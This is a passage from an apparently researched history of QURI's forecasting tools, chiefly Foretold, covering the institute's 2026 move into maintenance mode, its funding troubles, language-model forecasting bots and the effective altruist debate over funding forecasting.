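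One reader objected that most forecasters do not think in functions. For example, a forecaster might expect life expectancy to follow its recent trend until a cure for cancer arrives around 2030, then jump by three years in rich countries and, two years later, by 1.5 years in poor ones. The reader asked whether that sentence described the forecast better than code would. Gooen answered that nobody could score the sentence without knowing how uncertain its numbers were. He thought that simple trends with suitable uncertainty would give about 90% of the benefit. If someone spent only three times as long writing a function for 100 quantities as they would on a forecast for one, they could not expect each forecast to be as precise. The forecasts could still be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance would happen about 70% of the time.

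The proposal cited specialised precedents. Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, runs participants' models on hidden data, and the hedge fund Numerai scores models that predict financial markets. But Gooen acknowledged that such sites did not yet support functions for general questions about the future. He called QURI's own Squiggle Hub, a website for saving and sharing Squiggle models, a "minimal but promising example".

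In a later comment on the proposal, Gooen wrote that over the past year he had become "much less enamored" of the idea because of advances in large language models, the AI systems behind modern chatbots. He now expected that people would ask a model for a forecast when they needed one and that the model would do much of the work on the spot, so stored functions would matter less. He suggested that people could score the language model itself instead of each function.

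## The formal closure in 2026 and the reasons QURI gave

On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that QURI would stop developing software and doing research. It would keep Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost (an app that uses language models to criticise written drafts) online, and would wind down Foretold and Metaforecast. Gooen wrote that these two had not been "functioning for some time" and that QURI would now take steps to end them formally.

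He wrote almost nothing else about Foretold and did not explain when or why the site stopped working. Nobody asked in the comments, where Sempere wrote only "End of an era". Metaforecast was still collecting Foretold's forecasts in March 2021, so the site must have stopped working sometime in the next five years.

### Why some projects survived

Gooen did not explain how he chose, but his remarks suggest two reasons. Researchers he considered impactful still used Guesstimate and Squiggle, and both were cheap and fairly simple to run. QURI had enough committed funding to pay for servers, software upkeep, legal work and bookkeeping for at least four years, and he expected the costs to fall. The upkeep covers security updates and, when someone has time, reviewing code from outside contributors. QURI no longer has full-time employees, but Gooen remains president of its board and a couple of part-time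 contractors still work for it.

Foretold and Metaforecast probably needed more attention than Guesstimate because of how they worked. Someone who opens an old Guesstimate model can recalculate it alone. Foretold needed active groups and someone to run the site for them. Metaforecast relied on code that read forecasts from other platforms, and a change to any of those platforms could break that code.

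RoastMyPost fits this explanation less well. Apps that call a language model usually cost money each time someone uses them, and Gooen did not include RoastMyPost among the tools he called cheap. He may have kept it because it still worked.

### What is left of Foretold

Foretold's software should outlast the site. Anyone may copy the code and run the app separately, according to Foretold's code page. The project still had four public code repositories in 2024. Gooen asked anyone interested in reviving or maintaining any of the projects to contact him. A new operator would have to set up a server and a database, replace outdated software components, and start without questions or users.

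The forecasts are less well preserved. Foretold kept them in its database, separate from the code, and there seems to be no public copy of the whole database. Gooen did not mention an archive. The organisers of the 2019 amplification experiment, the best-documented use of the site, published their data. Metaforecast's copies are a poor substitute for the full database because its first version left out distribution forecasts. Releasing the whole database would also be awkward because some communities were private.

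### Why QURI stopped

QURI's team had always been small. Sempere did research full-time for a few years, and Matyuhin later worked full-time on Squiggle, but for the last year the team was mainly Gooen. He thought it had been fairly efficient for its size and budget but could not move as quickly as it wanted. Recently he had felt "particularly constrained by compute budgets", which probably refers to the cost of running language models. He had also become more concerned that very powerful AI might arrive soon. Google DeepMind then offered him a job in AI safety. He decided this had a higher expected value for him than continuing QURI, and he was due to start the following week. He thought he was unlikely ever to return to QURI full-time.

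In 2019 Gooen had said he would switch projects for this sort of reason. But the DeepMind job cannot be why he set Foretold aside, because he probably stopped developing the site by the end of 2020, more than five years before he announced the move. Compute budgets are also an unlikely explanation, since Foretold relied on human forecasters and fairly simple bots. Of the reasons he gave in 2026, only the small team plausibly also explains why he stopped work on Foretold, though he did not make that connection himself.

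### Funders and customers

Dawn Drescher, who was trying to return to AI safety grantmaking, offered in the comments to take over QURI. She wanted to turn it into something like an incubator, and estimated that this would cost about $1 million over two years. Gooen replied that there wasn't much to take over, because QURI had a simple brand and a niche community but no staff and little intellectual property. He also doubted she could easily raise the money. QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million, a year at a time, and had still found fundraising hard.

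Gooen gave two examples of funders who had taken an interest in this kind of work and then "closed fairly quickly". One was the Future Fund, which was financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The fund had given QURI $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on the institute. By then QURI had also received more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

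His other example was the Forecasting Fund at Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. The fund's last *Request for Proposals* was for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, with a planned budget of $8 million to $10 million. It cited SquiggleAI, QURI's app for writing Squiggle models with a language model, as existing work in one of the areas the fund wanted to support. Applications closed on 7 February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving added that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including a fund for work on advanced AI.

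QURI's announcement came less than three months later, but Gooen mentioned the fund's closure only as a warning to Drescher, not as a reason for the decision. He told her that most effective altruist funders now focused on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. He thought wealth from the AI company Anthropic might change that, but he had not seen it happen yet. The two closures came too late to explain why he set Foretold aside, though they may help explain why nobody revived it.

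Drescher also asked why Guesstimate and Squiggle had not worked as businesses. Gooen answered that the market was small and that reaching a larger one would probably have meant changing direction. He said the commercial route would have looked better with an obvious cofounder to handle the business side. His main goal was to help effective altruist and rationalist researchers, and he suspected a stronger commercial focus would have served them less well. He was also more motivated to work with nonprofits than to sell to companies.

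He was not asked about Foretold. It would probably have been even harder to sell, because a company that bought it would have had to persuade a group of employees to keep forecasting.

### Language models as competitors

Gooen also thought that language models were changing the value of decision tools. He wrote that Squiggle had many strengths, but that he wasn't sure it offered enough to support a large company now that the models had become much more powerful.

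Recent forecasting contests show how much the models have improved. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

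If Metaculus calculated these points in its usual way, as 100 times the difference between natural logarithms, the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher on a typical yes-or-no question in 2025. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%.

Four of the professionals still individually outscored every bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so an organisation would need to know which bots to use. But in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate benchmark. The institute (FRI) studies forecasting methods and was co-founded by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters well known.

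Foretold's software would still have had a use alongside good bots. It had accepted and scored bots since 2019, and people who rely on bots still need a record of which ones have been accurate. But the amplification experiment suggested that capable forecasters were hard to find, and a platform for gathering them is less valuable if a language model can do the same work. Bots might have helped Foretold's private groups most, because a small organisation could have got a useful aggregate without taking much of its staff's time.

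### The dispute over funding forecasting

In 2026 effective altruists also argued over whether to fund forecasting at all. The EA Forum post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimated that effective altruist funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without showing that it had improved important decisions. Its author had been ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The post said much of the money had gone to platforms and tools, "even entire programming languages like Squiggle". It argued that if forecasts were really useful, funders would mostly be paying teams of forecasters to answer important questions, but that supporters had instead started with a tool they liked and looked for problems to solve with it.

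The $100 million figure is rough. The author had added up grants from a funder's spreadsheets, and a representative of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, replied that it had not received the millions the post attributed to it. Foretold's early grants of $90,000 would still be less than a thousandth of the total.

The complaint about starting with the tool fits Foretold better. According to its code page, its makers hoped to identify the most promising uses "over the coming years". That was a reasonable way to run a cheap experiment, but it meant that Foretold was not aimed at improving any particular decision. There also seems to be no public example of a forecast on the site changing a decision.

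The author also argued that the market would fund platforms anyway, since the betting companies Kalshi and Polymarket had each raised billions of dollars. This has little bearing on Foretold, because those companies profit from public betting, much of it on sports. They have no obvious reason to build private tools for a charity that wants to predict how long its next hire will take, so a donor may have to pay for such tools if they are worth having.

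In a long reply, FRI's chief executive, who acknowledged having a stake in the question, shared many of the concerns but thought forecasting research had already influenced important decisions. Most of the examples were confidential, including work with AI companies on their safety policies and advice to US national security officials. One public example was FRI's tournament on existential risks, whose participants predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. That forecast partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund better benchmarks.

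This reply is a better defense of FRI's work than of platforms like Foretold. FRI selects and pays experts, and often asks them what would happen if a government or company adopted a particular policy. The chief executive wrote that typical platforms do not attract the experts policymakers rely on, and that forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research. Foretold could have hosted such studies, but it would have been a small part of them. The point about confidentiality helps Foretold's case a little, because private forecasts can be useful without leaving public evidence. But FRI shared details of its confidential work with its funders, and there is no sign that Foretold's users did anything similar.

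In another reply, a researcher who works with social science forecasts said that even five forecasts capture much of the benefit of a crowd, and that averaging had cut the mean squared error by about 60% in their own data. This fits the amplification experiment, where most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, and suggests that small private groups could have worked. But the researcher was describing forecasters who often know the subject well, and another commenter doubted that ordinary participants on public sites would do as well on technical questions.

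On LessWrong, a reader of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* pointed out that a tool built before anyone needs it can save years when a suitable problem appears. Foretold modestly supports this, since work on its input box led to Squiggle, which researchers still use. Whether that justifies the early grants depends on how much Squiggle has improved those researchers' decisions, which is the evidence the post called for.

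A grant investigator at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, was sceptical for a different reason. They knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. Foretold's detailed curves may often have been more precise than its users needed, although a long tail can still matter to a decision. The investigator had recently looked into a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, and almost everyone interviewed thought the main benefit came from making the forecasts, because people had to write useful questions, break down their reasoning and bring disagreements into the open. Foretold's users had to do most of this work themselves, although the platform could record and score the resulting forecasts.
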